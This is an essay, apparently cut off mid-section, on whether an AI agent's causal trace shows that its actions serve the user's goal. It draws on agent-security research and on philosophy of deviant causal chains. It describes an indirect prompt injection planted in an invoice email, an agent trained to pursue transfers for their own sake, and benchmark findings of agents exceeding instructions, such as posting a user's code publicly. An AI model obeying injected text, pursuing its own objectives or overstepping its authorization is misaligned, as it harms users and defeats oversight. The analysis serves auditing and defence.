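# Can causal ancestry show that an AI agent's action serves the user's goal?

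## What does it mean for an AI agent's action to serve the user's goal?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as email, web browsers or payment systems. People use agents to sort mail, book travel, write software and buy things, and they often learn what the agent did only afterwards. Most agent software can record the agent's steps, so someone can trace a payment or a deleted file back to something the user typed. This shows where the action came from, but it is less clear whether it also shows that the agent acted for the sake of what the user wanted.

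Security research and the philosophy of action both bear on this problem, but they have developed largely apart. Security researchers have spent 2025 and 2026 building ways to trace, authorize and defend agents. Philosophers have argued for decades about a related puzzle, in which a person's intention causes the intended result, but in the wrong way, so the person has not brought it about intentionally.

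### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST describes an agent system as one or more generative models joined to "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets them use tools. A tool is any function the developer makes available to the model, such as searching an inbox or issuing a refund.

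OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how a model uses tools. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names one tool and the values to put into it. To find the weather in Paris, for example, the model names a weather tool and gives "Paris" as the location. The application, never the model, then runs the code. It sends the tool's output back to the model with the original prompt and the earlier call, and the model either writes its final answer or makes another call. This repeats as often as the task requires.

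He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, the description of a defence for agents, write this loop in one line. Let $T_u$ be the user's task, $A$ the agent's actions and $O$ the observations that come back from its tools. At the start of step $t$ the model has the context

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

and it draws its next action $A_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on $H_t$. Each tool call within $A_t$ is a pair, a function and its arguments. The new observations join the context, which becomes $H_{t+1}$, and the run ends when the model makes no further call.

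The context contains $T_u$ at every step, along with text that strangers may have written. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where an attacker places instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally take in trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input, and that attackers exploit this lack of separation.

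A trace is the record of such a run. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, a trace includes the instructions, the documents the agent retrieved, the tool calls and their outputs, anything the agent wrote to or read from memory, messages between agents, and the final response. A provenance trace also records which inputs, steps and parties an action came from.

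### The plumber's invoice

Suppose a user types: "pay the plumber's invoice in my inbox, up to 500 euros." The trace might look like this.

1. Request from the user: pay the plumber's invoice, limit 500 euros.
2. Call to the email tool: search for messages from the plumber.
3. Output: one message, with an invoice for 240 euros and an account number.
4. Call to the payment tool: 240 euros to that account number.
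5. Output: confirmation of the transfer from the bank.
6. Final message to the user: a report of the payment.

Nothing has gone wrong here, even though the user never typed the figure 240 or the account number. The agent had to get both from the email, since finding them was part of the task. He and colleagues treat this as the normal case, in which the user's instruction is the main cause of the tool call and outside content supplies evidence and parameters.

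### Four relations between request and action

At least four things connect the payment in step 4 to the request in step 1, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

The payment descends from the request. If the user had typed nothing, the agent would not have searched the inbox, found the email or sent any money. But everything the agent does in that run, including mistakes and thefts, descends from the request, because the request starts the run and stays in the context throughout.

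The request also permits the payment, since 240 euros is under the limit. But a request can cause an action without permitting it. If the invoice had been for 620 euros and the agent had paid it in full, the payment would have exceeded the limit but would still trace back to the user's request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. For each task they specified the instruction, the criteria for completing it and the actions that fell outside it, and they judged completion and overstepping separately. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts the user's code on the forum from the user's account. Agents overstepped more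 often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%).

The payment matches the content of the request when its payee and amount are those of the invoice the user meant. If the agent misreads the figure and sends 204 euros, the payment still has the right ancestry and is within the limit, but it doesn't match the request. Developers can automate a test for this. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for agent robustness, reprints a banking task in which the agent must pay a bill from a file, and the scoring code checks for a transaction of 98.70 to the right recipient. This is a reasonable way to score the task, but it gives the same result whatever led the agent to make the transfer.

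Finally, the agent may make the payment in order to achieve the request's goal, which is presumably that the plumber gets his money. This relation can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose the plumber's email includes a line telling any AI assistant that reads it to pay at once, which is a fairly harmless indirect prompt injection. One agent ignores the line and pays because the user asked it to. Another pays because of the line, and would have sent the same 240 euros even if the user had asked only for a list of unpaid bills. Both payments descend from the user's request, because the request led each agent to open the inbox. Both are within the limit and for the correct amount. The two traces could be identical, because both include the email whether or not the agent acted on the line.

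This can happen without an outside attacker. Suppose a developer trained an agent with a reward for completed transfers, and the agent now makes transfers whenever a request gives it the chance. It pays the plumber correctly, but it would also have paid him again for a bill the user had already settled if the inbox had contained a reminder for it. NIST lists the risk of an uncompromised model pursuing a misaligned objective separately from injection.

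In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On one common view, this is a single event that is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". By analogy, the transfer of 240 euros is one event that can be accurately described as paying the user's plumber, obeying a line in an email, or getting another transfer through. The entry in the trace fits all of these descriptions, but asking what the agent was acting for means asking which of them guided it.

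This way of talking may seem to credit software with a mind, and philosophers disagree about what that would take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing mental states is appropriate when it supports successful predictions of behaviour. Most defenders of the standard theory of action also require the right internal states with the right contents. We can ask about the invoice without settling this dispute. Something in the agent's workings selects one tool call over another, and it makes a practical difference whether the user's goal, a stranger's sentence or a habit left over from training guides that selection.

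Some security research already makes some of these distinctions. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) splits authorization into five conditions: intent, purpose, provenance, consent and delegation. Its purpose condition is narrower than the fourth relation above, since it concerns only which private information a disclosure may depend on. Even this narrower condition is hard to enforce, because the paper shows that a guard that inspects actions one at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect violations of any nontrivial condition of this kind. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the intent a user expresses, the intent the software infers, and the part of the inferred intent that existing policy still allows. It ties its "intent certificate" to the content of the request and explicitly leaves out the user's mental state, which can't be observed.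 The certificate bears on permission and match, but not on what guided the agent.

### Acting for a goal and advancing it

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, criticize the field for using "verified" to mean both that an action would follow the rules and that it would do what the user wanted. The criticism is fair, but the question of whether an action would do what the user wanted needs dividing further, because an action can do what the user wanted without the agent having done it for that reason.

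The reverse happens too. Suppose a thief has replaced the account number on the plumber's invoice with their own. The agent sees no sign of tampering and pays that account. The payment is a failure because the plumber receives nothing, but the agent still acted for the user's goal because it was trying to get the plumber paid.

| Variant | Descent | Permission | Match | Purpose | Plumber gets his money |
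|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invoice is for 620 euros, agent pays in full | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent misreads the amount and pays 204 euros | yes | yes | no | yes | in part |
| Agent obeys the impatient plumber's line | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Agent pursues transfers for their own sake | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Thief has changed the account number | yes | yes | yes, on paper | yes | no |

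Philosophers have standard terms for the difference between the last two columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour or justify an act, from motivating reasons, which the person takes to favour the act and is guided by. An earlier version of the entry gives the example of Lancelot, who campaigns to save the rainforest without really caring about it. There may be excellent reasons for his campaign, but they aren't what motivates him. Similarly, a debt to the plumber is a normative reason for the payment, however the agent came to make it.

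Even when a payment is correct, the user should care why the agent made it, mostly because the reason affects what the agent will do later. An agent that paid because of a line in an email will receive other emails and could act on those too, and an agent inclined to make transfers will have other chances to make them. A correct payment is weak evidence about whether the agent has either tendency.

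### The question, and who needs an answer

A complete, untampered trace might show an unbroken chain of causes from the user's request to the agent's action. What else must be true of that chain for the agent to have acted for the user's goal, and could any trace or test establish it?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats a closely related question as central to the field: how to judge whether an agent's action aligns with the user's intent, given that users cannot list in advance every permission a task will need. Bhatia and Neuman doubt that a definitive answer is possible. They argue that intent has no formal definition and that nobody can observe the user's mind afterwards to confirm a match, so an honest system should report an estimate and its confidence. Their argument is strongest when the user's wishes are vague. In the case of the plumber's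 invoice, the user's wish is clear enough, and most of the remaining doubt is about the agent.

The payments industry has the most immediate use for an answer. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, introduces Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase, so that the parties can use it to settle disputes. Verifiable Intent aligns with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which users sign "mandates" that authorize a purchase or set limits on it. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and then assembles a mandate, but the specification doesn't cover how the agent works this out. Verified mandates can then serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. Bhatia and Neuman find the engineering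 sound but object to the name, which they think could lead auditors, regulators and users to believe that someone has solved the harder problem.

Auditors have a similar need. *Right to History* (2026) asks for records that let people know what happened, prove it to third parties and verify that the agent stayed within authorized bounds. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) would go further by requiring proof that an action, such as approving an invoice, satisfies a formal specification before the agent takes it. An auditor with both could rule out the payment of 620 euros, but the agent that obeyed the plumber's line and the one disposed to make transfers would still pass.

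For courts, the question of whether an action serves the user's goal is close to the legal idea of agency. The American Law Institute's definition, which Zhang and colleagues quote, has the agent act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". Control is largely a matter of permission, but "on the principal's behalf" sounds more like purpose. A judge who has to divide a loss between the user, the company that supplied the agent and whoever planted a line in an email would want to know which of them the agent was in effect working for when it paid. The obvious way to get a log that settles this is to require that the user's request cause the action "in the right way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard philosophical theory of action uses the same words to describe how mental states must cause an intentional act.

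## Why is it not enough that an intention caused the action?

The words "in the right way" correct a simpler theory, that a person acts for a reason when that reason causes the act. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for the simpler theory in 1963, and in 1973 he discussed cases where it fails. Both papers are in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

### Having a reason and acting on it

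For Davidson, a reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. For example, someone who flips a switch wants light and believes that flipping the switch will produce it. Together, the attitude and the belief make sense of the act from that person's point of view. But a person can have a reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason.

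In Davidson's example, a poisoner has two motives for killing Charles, to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the poisoning, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives another example. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he could get either at Gus the barber's, but he goes there for the haircut. Both desires fit the trip equally well, so their content can't explain why only one of them is his reason. On Davidson's account, the difference is that the desire for a haircut caused the trip.

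Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an act by showing what kind of act it is. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm near a turning. Once we know that he means to signal, we understand the movement as a signal, and Melden held that causes add nothing to this understanding. Davidson replied that a driver could be near a turning, know that he ought to signal and know how, yet raise his arm for another reason, such as to wave to a friend. The circumstances give him a reason to raise his arm but don't show whether he raised it for that reason.

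In *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, Kietzmann (2022) describes this argument as an inference to the best explanation, so it holds only until someone finds a better account of the "because" in "he did it because he wanted a haircut". Philosophers call the task of finding one Davidson's challenge.

Some philosophers use counterfactuals to identify the reason a person acted on. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would still have eaten asparagus that wasn't delicious, but not asparagus that wasn't healthy, then health was her reason. Defenders of this approach say that such counterfactuals reflect the purpose of the act and don't rest on causes. A causal theorist can fairly ask what makes the counterfactuals true if causes don't.

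Kietzmann prefers two other answers. For Elizabeth Anscombe, the operative reason is the one the agent knows as her own without observation or inference. For G. H. von Wright, it is the one that agrees with the agent's self-understanding and best fits her character and biography. The poisoner is a problem for Anscombe's answer because he may not recognize his own motive, and for von Wright's if both motives are in character. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, acknowledges the common view that non-causal accounts fail to meet the challenge and proposes a new kind of answer. The challenge is still open, but the causal answer remains the standard one.

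It is also the most practical answer for someone auditing an AI agent. We can't assume that a language model knows its own reasons in Anscombe's sense, and an agent that started running ten minutes ago has little history. If the operative reason is whichever one caused the act, an auditor has to look for causes to find out what the agent was acting for, and a provenance trace seems to be the right record to search.

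However, causal ancestry is a much weaker condition than Davidson's, since the user's request is a causal ancestor of the payment even when the agent pays because of the line in the plumber's email. Applied to software, Davidson's test would require that the aim of getting the plumber paid, or whatever plays that role in the agent's workings, caused the payment. This is harder to establish than descent from the request, but it still would not be enough.

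### The climber and the wild pigs

Davidson had already warned in a footnote to the 1963 paper that a fitting reason and a causal link don't fully define acting for a reason. He was optimistic then that someone could supply the missing conditions, but by 1973, in "Freedom to Act", he no longer was, largely because of the following case.

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief unnerve him so much that he loosens his hold. His reason fits what happened and caused it, but he never chose to let go and didn't do so intentionally.

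In a second case, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man acted on his desire to kill the victim, and the victim died as a result, but it sounds wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

There is a general recipe for such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the basic form of a causal theory, which amounts to this:

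$$B \text{ is an intentional action} \iff S_1, \dots, S_n \text{ caused } B$$

Here $B$ is a bodily movement and the $S$s are mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions. We can build a counterexample by keeping the states and the movement but replacing the normal causal route between them with an abnormal one, such as an attack of nerves. The new case still satisfies the formula because the formula specifies only the two ends of the causal chain.

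Adding more mental states doesn't help. Davidson considers requiring that the climber's belief and desire first cause him to want to loosen his hold, but this doesn't explain how the first want must cause the second, or how the second must cause the movement. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* makes the same point about intentions. The climber could intend to let go immediately, and then lose control of his hands before he acts on that intention.

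The recipe produces movements that have the right mental causes but aren't intentional. It doesn't produce intentional actions that lack such causes, so a causal theorist can still say, as Davidson did, that every intentional action has a suitable mental cause. The same asymmetry applies to traces. If a payment had no causal link to the user's request, that would be strong evidence that the agent wasn't carrying out the request, but an unbroken link is much weaker evidence that it was.

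### Where the chain goes wrong

Philosophers sort deviant causal chains by where they go wrong. In basic deviance, the chain goes wrong between the intention and the agent's own movement, as with the climber. In another example, from Mele's *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains* (1987), a chemist working with cyanide near a colleague's tea wants to kill the colleague and believes that some cyanide in the tea would do it. The thought is so upsetting that the chemist's hands shake and some of the cyanide falls in. Mele says it is more apt to say that the poison fell from the chemist's hands than that the chemist dropped it. In cases like this, the person has not acted at all.

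In consequential deviance, the agent moves as intended, but the causal chain goes wrong between the movement and its result. The gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, and only the death came about in the wrong way. The chain can also go wrong inside the agent's body. Keil quotes a case from Ralf Stoecker in which a man injects himself with a useless remedy for nausea. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. The chain goes wrong after he has acted, so this is consequential deviance, like the case of the wild pigs. For an AI agent, the natural place to divide action from result is the tool call, since that is the agent's output.

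Mele believed that other philosophers had solved both of these problems, but he identified a third, tertiary deviance, in which the causal chain goes wrong before the agent forms the intention. In his example, Fred is taking a multiple-choice test. He first circles the letters of the answers he is sure of on the question sheet, planning to copy them to the answer sheet later. At question 45 he is confident that the answer is the word "bee", which is printed next to the letter a. His pencil slips and he circles b, which happens to be the correct answer. Later he sees the circled b and fills in the space for b, intending to give the right answer.

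Fred's intention causes him to give the right answer, and nothing goes wrong while he fills in the space. But his success is too accidental to be intentional. Mele was criticizing Myles Brand's analysis, on which an action is intentional if the agent has a plan that includes it and follows that plan. When Fred fills in the space, he follows a very simple plan to give the right answer by filling in b. He would have failed to follow a more detailed plan, such as copying the letter printed next to "bee", but Mele's point is that Fred needn't have any such plan in mind by then.

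Later experiments give Mele's verdict some support. In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) argue that luck in what an agent believes can undermine both know-how and intentional action, and they report experiments in which people's judgments fit this claim. Fred is lucky in this way, because his belief that b is correct is true only by accident.

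In *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed* (*Crítica*, 1989), Adams replies to Mele that people act intentionally when they control their movements through feedback. They compare what they are doing with what they intend, correct any errors, and move as they do because of this process. An observer could break the feedback loop by holding someone's arm still, blindfolding them, or giving them false information about what they have done. Adams thinks false information broke the loop for Fred, who meant to circle the letter next to "bee" but confused the word with the letter b and took his mistake for a success. Adams argues that from then on, Fred's answer to question 45 was out of his control.

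This is a good diagnosis of Fred's mistake, but it fits awkwardly with a footnote in which Adams grants that Fred may have only the simple plan when he fills in the answer sheet, perhaps because he has forgotten the earlier one. The feedback loop works for the simple plan, since Fred sees a b, means to fill in b, and would notice if his pencil strayed to c. The loop is broken only if Fred's earlier goal of circling the letter next to "bee" still counts. Adams therefore has to treat the circling and the filling in as parts of one long action. That is reasonable for someone working through a test, but he doesn't explain how far back an action can extend.

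Suppose Fred had skipped question 45, and a printing fault had left a ring around b that he later mistook for his own. He would again give the right answer by luck, but this time he would not have failed at an earlier goal of circling the letter next to "bee". Adams could still say that Fred was misinformed, but then any lucky belief would seem to count as a loss of control. Keil also complains that Adams relies on an unanalysed notion of control, which is a little harsh, since Adams describes control in terms of feedback. Adams's reply explains what went wrong in the original case, but it doesn't settle how to rule out tertiary deviance in general.

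### Davidson's pessimism

Davidson thought the problem of the pigs might be solved by David Armstrong's suggestion that the result must come about roughly as the agent's practical reasoning laid out. The gunman reasoned that the trigger would fire the gun and the bullet would hit the victim, and his reasoning didn't include the pigs. But Davidson called the climber's problem insurmountable. He could say that the climber's attitudes must cause the movement "in the right way", but he despaired of saying what the right way is.

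Davidson had a further argument for this conclusion. If someone did list conditions that excluded every deviant chain, the list would support a law that an intentional action of a certain type follows whenever those conditions hold. The law wouldn't need to mention causes, because in Davidson's view we talk of causes when we lack detailed and accurate laws. He called the unavoidable mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance". But he thought nobody could find such a law. If its conditions mention beliefs and desires, they will need vague qualifications, such as that the person has no "overriding" desire, and it is hard to say which desires are overriding except by seeing what the person does. If its conditions are physical, the law has to connect physical states strictly with mental ones, and Davidson argued elsewhere that no such strict laws are possible.

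Keil agrees with Davidson and adds that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant chains. The agent's plans do not always supply one either, because they leave most details open. Keil compares plans to a novel. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact of the matter. Similarly, the gunman had no plan to avoid the pigs, because he never thought of them. On Keil's view, a deviant chain departs from what the agent would specify afterwards, once he knows what happened and can say "I didn't mean to do it like that." The user's one-sentence request to pay the plumber's invoice also leaves open almost everything about how the payment should come about.

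Davidson's argument is strongest against an exact definition. It still allows a rough test that catches most deviant chains, and philosophers have proposed several, including tests of how closely the behaviour follows the intention. Davidson still held that reasons are causes, and denied only that anyone could fully spell out how they must cause an action.

### A correct payment by accident

The plumber's invoice can also be paid through a deviant causal chain. The user makes the same request as before, and the agent finds the invoice for 240 euros and notes that it should pay it. But loading the email's very large attachment crashes the software around the model before the model can make a payment call. When the software restarts, a faulty recovery routine repeats the last transfer on file. By coincidence, that was last year's payment to the same plumber, for the same amount and to the same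 account. The bank confirms the transfer, and the agent tells the user that it has paid the invoice.

This payment descends from the request, because without the request the agent wouldn't have loaded the email and the software wouldn't have crashed. The payment is within the limit, and its payee and amount are correct. The agent was also pursuing the user's goal when it opened the message. But it didn't make the payment for the sake of that goal, just as the climber didn't let go in order to save himself. If the invoice had been for 310 euros, the routine would still have sent 240. Unlike in the case where the agent obeys a line in the plumber's email, no rival instruction guided the payment either.

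In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien tested how people judge a similar accident. The 142 participants read about a girl who wants a green gumball from a machine with two containers, one mostly green and the other mostly purple. She presses the button for the mostly green container. In some versions the machine works normally. In others it draws from the mostly purple container by mistake, but a green gumball comes out anyway. Participants rated their agreement that she got a green gumball intentionally on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.65 when the machine worked and 3.14 when it made the mistake, although her state of mind was the same. The mistake made more difference when she knew what the buttons did than when she had picked one at random.

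Participants also became less willing to say that she got a green gumball because she wanted one, with the average falling from 4.25 to 3.21. This suggests that the everyday word "because" already partly means "in the right way". If an engineer reports that a payment happened because of the user's request, meaning only that the trace leads back to it, many listeners will hear a stronger claim. The experiment only partly matches the crash, because the machine goes wrong after the girl has pressed the button, which makes it a case of consequential deviance. Quillien suggests that people may judge basic deviance differently, by how far the chain departs from the way desires typically lead to actions.

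Where the fault occurs also matters for the agent. Suppose it makes a correct payment call, but the call crashes the bank's software, which then repeats last year's transfer. This is consequential deviance. Or suppose the agent copies the account number into its notes with one digit wrong and later pays that number, which happens to be the plumber's new account. This is tertiary deviance, and the agent is in much the same position as Fred. In both cases the agent acted for the user's goal, because it was trying to get the plumber paid, and it succeeded by luck. The original crash is the only case in which the payment went out without the agent making it for any purpose.

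With a sufficiently detailed log, an auditor could see the whole route from the request to the payment, including the crash and the recovery routine, but would still need a standard for deciding which routes are normal. Armstrong compared cases like the climber's to a computer whose internal processes have become disorganized, and Keil objected that nothing in the climber's practical reasoning had malfunctioned. The comparison works better for actual software, because developers can say what a recovery routine is supposed to do. It helps less with the model itself, because developers train a model to choose its tool calls without writing down how it should choose them.

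## Which conditions have been proposed to rule out deviant chains, and do they work?

Davidson despaired of saying what "in the right way" means, but most causal theorists kept trying. They proposed that the chain must contain no gap, or follow the agent's plan, or vary with what the agent intends, or stay under the agent's guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these and several other attempts but reports no agreed solution. An auditor can still use the conditions, because most catch some deviant chains that a plain trace would miss. The theorists wrote mainly about people, so applying their conditions to the plumber's invoice extends them to a case the theorists did not discuss.

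### Leaving no gap

Myles Brand required an intention to be the proximate cause of a movement, so that nothing happens between the intention and the start of the bodily process that produces the movement. Mele has defended a condition of this kind. The climber's intention leads him to let go only by causing an attack of nerves, so it isn't the proximate cause of his letting go, and under this condition he hasn't acted.

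Keil objects that this excludes too much. People often act intentionally even though time passes and other things happen between the intention and the movement. Brand would have to say which intervening events to rule out, and that was the original question. For example, the invoice agent might decide to pay, look up the bank's code and then make the payment call. The lookup comes between the decision and the call but does no harm.

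Mele later described a more promising version, also discussed by Keil, in which an agent's motor system shuts down whenever anything foreign interferes with the normal guidance of its movements. Nerves might stop such a climber from acting, but they could never make him drop his partner. Mele admits that he has only stipulated this and leaves open whether humans work that way, but engineers can build software that does. If the payment system refused every transfer that didn't come directly from a tool call by the model, the recovery routine could not have repeated last year's payment. This would prevent basic deviance in payments, but it wouldn't help with a fault at the bank, which comes after the call, or a wrong digit in the agent's notes, which comes before it.

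### Following the plan

The wild pigs case needs a different treatment, because the chain went wrong only after the gunman had fired. In 1994, Mele and Paul Moser proposed a full definition of intentional action. One of its conditions is that the agent follows, and so is guided by, a plan that is part of her intention. Di Nucci quotes and criticizes the definition in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013).

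Di Nucci thinks this changes the example. The gunman intended to shoot his victim dead, which could happen in many ways, and Mele and Moser have added an intention to do it by hitting the victim in the chest. A deviant case can still fit this more detailed plan. The bullet hits the chest, a bulletproof vest stops it, and the victim falls onto a knife and dies. If we add that the bullet itself must kill, someone can invent another case, and if we keep adding details in response, the plan will end up with more detail than anyone has in mind when they act.

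Di Nucci also describes a gunman, Ian, whose bullet is going to miss until an invisible superhero steers it in flight to exactly the spot Ian had chosen. Everything in Ian's plan comes true, but Di Nucci denies that Ian killed the victim.

These cases count more against the condition about plans than against the definition as a whole. Mele and Moser also require that the actual process not differ significantly from the one the agent's evidence made likely, unless the agent succeeds through a reliable skill, and that the agent have reliable control over a reliable means to the result. Ian had no evidence that a superhero would intervene, and the superhero's steering is not one of Ian's skills, so the full definition seems to give the right answer. But it uses the word "suitably" five times, which is uncomfortably close to saying "in the right way".

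An action can be intentional even if events depart slightly from the plan. In an example Keil takes from Carl Ginet, a footballer shoots and the goalkeeper touches the ball, which goes in on a slightly different path. The footballer never planned for the touch, but he still scored intentionally. Christoph Lumer suggests asking whether the agent would have acted the same way if he had known about the complication. The footballer would have. An AI agent that knew the attachment would crash its software would not have opened it, so under Lumer's test, the crash correctly counts as a deviation.

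The test works less well for someone who cares only about the result. A gunman who didn't mind how his victim died might have fired the same shot if he had foreseen the pigs, but that doesn't make the actual killing intentional. Keil would reply that a gunman who foresaw the pigs would have made them part of his plan. That is true, but the actual gunman had no such plan.

### Varying the intention

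John Bishop looked for a condition that doesn't depend on how much detail a plan contains. Under his sensitivity condition, an agent exercises control only if the behaviour would have differed to match a different intention, over a wide enough range of intentions. The climber fails this condition because his nervousness would still have opened both hands if he had intended to let the rope out slowly or to loosen only his left hand. The recovery routine also fails it, because it would have sent the same sum whatever was on the invoice.

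Christopher Peacocke's stricter version requires a one-to-one relation between the content of the intention and the behaviour. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) discusses a counterexample from Scott Sehon. A baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds, but he would have moved it at the same speed if he had aimed for 69 or 71. His control isn't precise enough to meet Peacocke's condition, although the movement is clearly intentional. We can repair the condition by matching ranges of intentions with ranges of behaviour.

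Erasmus Mayr thinks this repair fails for abilities that are either on or off. Suppose one man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way. Another man can't wiggle his, but his intention to do so triggers a freak process that makes them wiggle. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and neither man could have produced a different wiggle by intending one. Mayr concludes that sensitivity can't be used to distinguish the two men. Shepherd replies that the first man could do it again and the second couldn't. This is a good reply, but it relies on how reliably the intention produces the wiggle rather than on how the wiggle varies with what the man intends.

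Markus Schlosser appealed to content in another way, arguing that the climber's intention doesn't cause the loosening in virtue of its content, because it works through nervousness, which has no content. Torbjörn Tännsjö answered that ordinary actions also include plenty of movements that don't respond to the content of a wish or intention. When someone kicks a ball, for example, many small movements of the legs just happen. Di Nucci objects that the content of the climber's intention did matter. It unnerved him because it was an intention to drop a man, and an intention to have a drink after the climb wouldn't have had that effect.

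Di Nucci's point counts against Schlosser but not Bishop. The content of the climber's intention affected whether his hands opened but not how they opened, so the behaviour didn't vary in step with the intention as Bishop requires. For an agent that pays bills, the comparable requirement is that changing the request from "pay the invoice" to "list my unpaid bills" replaces the payment with a list. It isn't enough for some change in the request to affect the payment.

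### Staying ready to intervene

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that causal theorists should look at whether the agent guides a movement while it is happening, rather than at what came before it. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he doesn't touch the controls. The car still moves under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. Kieran Setiya builds this idea into a causal theory by requiring that a desire cause the behaviour and continue to guide it. The climber's case fails this requirement because his desire stopped guiding his hands once his nerves took over.

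A software agent can be in the same position as the coasting driver. Suppose a standing order will pay the plumber's invoice tomorrow, and the agent checks the order and leaves it unchanged. The trace contains no payment call, but the payment may still be under the agent's guidance if the agent would have corrected a wrong amount.

Mele thinks that even the driver's case supports the causal theory, because the driver could hardly be satisfied with the car's progress without some desire or intention about it. Di Nucci replies that the driver may simply intend to get home and have no intention to coast. He also draws on Carolina Sartorio, who argues that a bystander fails to save a drowning child because he didn't form an intention to jump in, and that the lack of this intention explains his failure better than any intention to stay out. If she is right, an auditor who looks only for a decision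 to leave the standing order alone may be looking for one that was never made.

Guidance is less useful for results that happen after the agent has finished acting. Keil makes this point against John Searle, who required the content of an intention to remain effective throughout the action. A gunman can't control the bullet after he fires it, but he has killed intentionally if it hits the victim in the ordinary way. Similarly, the invoice agent can't steer a transfer once it is inside the bank's systems.

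Frankfurt's account also needs a way to tell who or what is guiding an action. He describes guidance as the activity of a mechanism that is ready to make compensating adjustments, and he accepts that guidance by some such mechanisms in a person's body isn't guidance by the person. A routine that resends failed transfers makes compensating adjustments too. It would keep trying to pay the plumber even if the model had since received information that the user had paid him in cash.

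### Causes that fit their effects

In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell argues that the fault lies in the causal claim itself. He uses Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes exactly as much detail as the effect required. In Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle but not at a blue one.

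McDonnell applies this to the climber. The thought of harming someone unnerved him, and the details about ropes and grip weren't needed to do so. The actual cause was therefore a thought too general to match what his hands did. The crash fits this diagnosis well. Any email with an attachment of that size would have crashed the software, so the plumber's invoice in this one was an unnecessary detail.

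But the condition fails if we change the climber example slightly. Suppose he has a particular horror of ropes slipping, and no other thought of harming people would have disturbed him. Each link now seems proportional, yet he still drops his partner by accident. The condition also excludes some genuine intentional actions. The pitcher's intention to move his arm at exactly 70 miles an hour is more specific than the movement required, since an intention to move it at about 70 would have produced the same movement.

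McDonnell himself raises a related worry that proportionality may be a test of good explanations rather than of causes, since hemlock killed Socrates even though many other poisons would have killed him too. McDonnell thinks a theory of action can adopt the condition without settling this question, but the pitcher example shows that the condition would cause problems there too.

Wayne Wu starts from a psychological problem that he calls the Many-Many Problem. A person usually faces many things she could act on and many ways to respond to them, and to act she must link one of those things to one response. In a normal action, her intention solves the problem by directing her attention to a target and linking the target to a response. Creatures that can respond to a stimulus in only one way never face the problem, and Wu denies that they act. When the climber's nerves take over, his intention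 no longer links a target to a response.

Shepherd objects to Wu's requirement that the intention direct "appropriate" links between attention and response. If some of these links are deviant, Wu still has to say which ones. If all of them count as appropriate, the word adds nothing, and Wu would have to assume that attention never goes wrong. Shepherd also doubts that every kind of agent must work as humans do. This matters for software, because the component of a language model called "attention" may not have the role that Wu describes.

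### Shepherd's definition

Shepherd focuses on what an agent can do repeatedly rather than on particular mechanisms. Someone with control over a result can produce it again when conditions change a little. One of his examples is Frankie, a poor batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit one and his intention led to the swing, but he would probably have missed if the pitch had been an inch higher or slightly faster.

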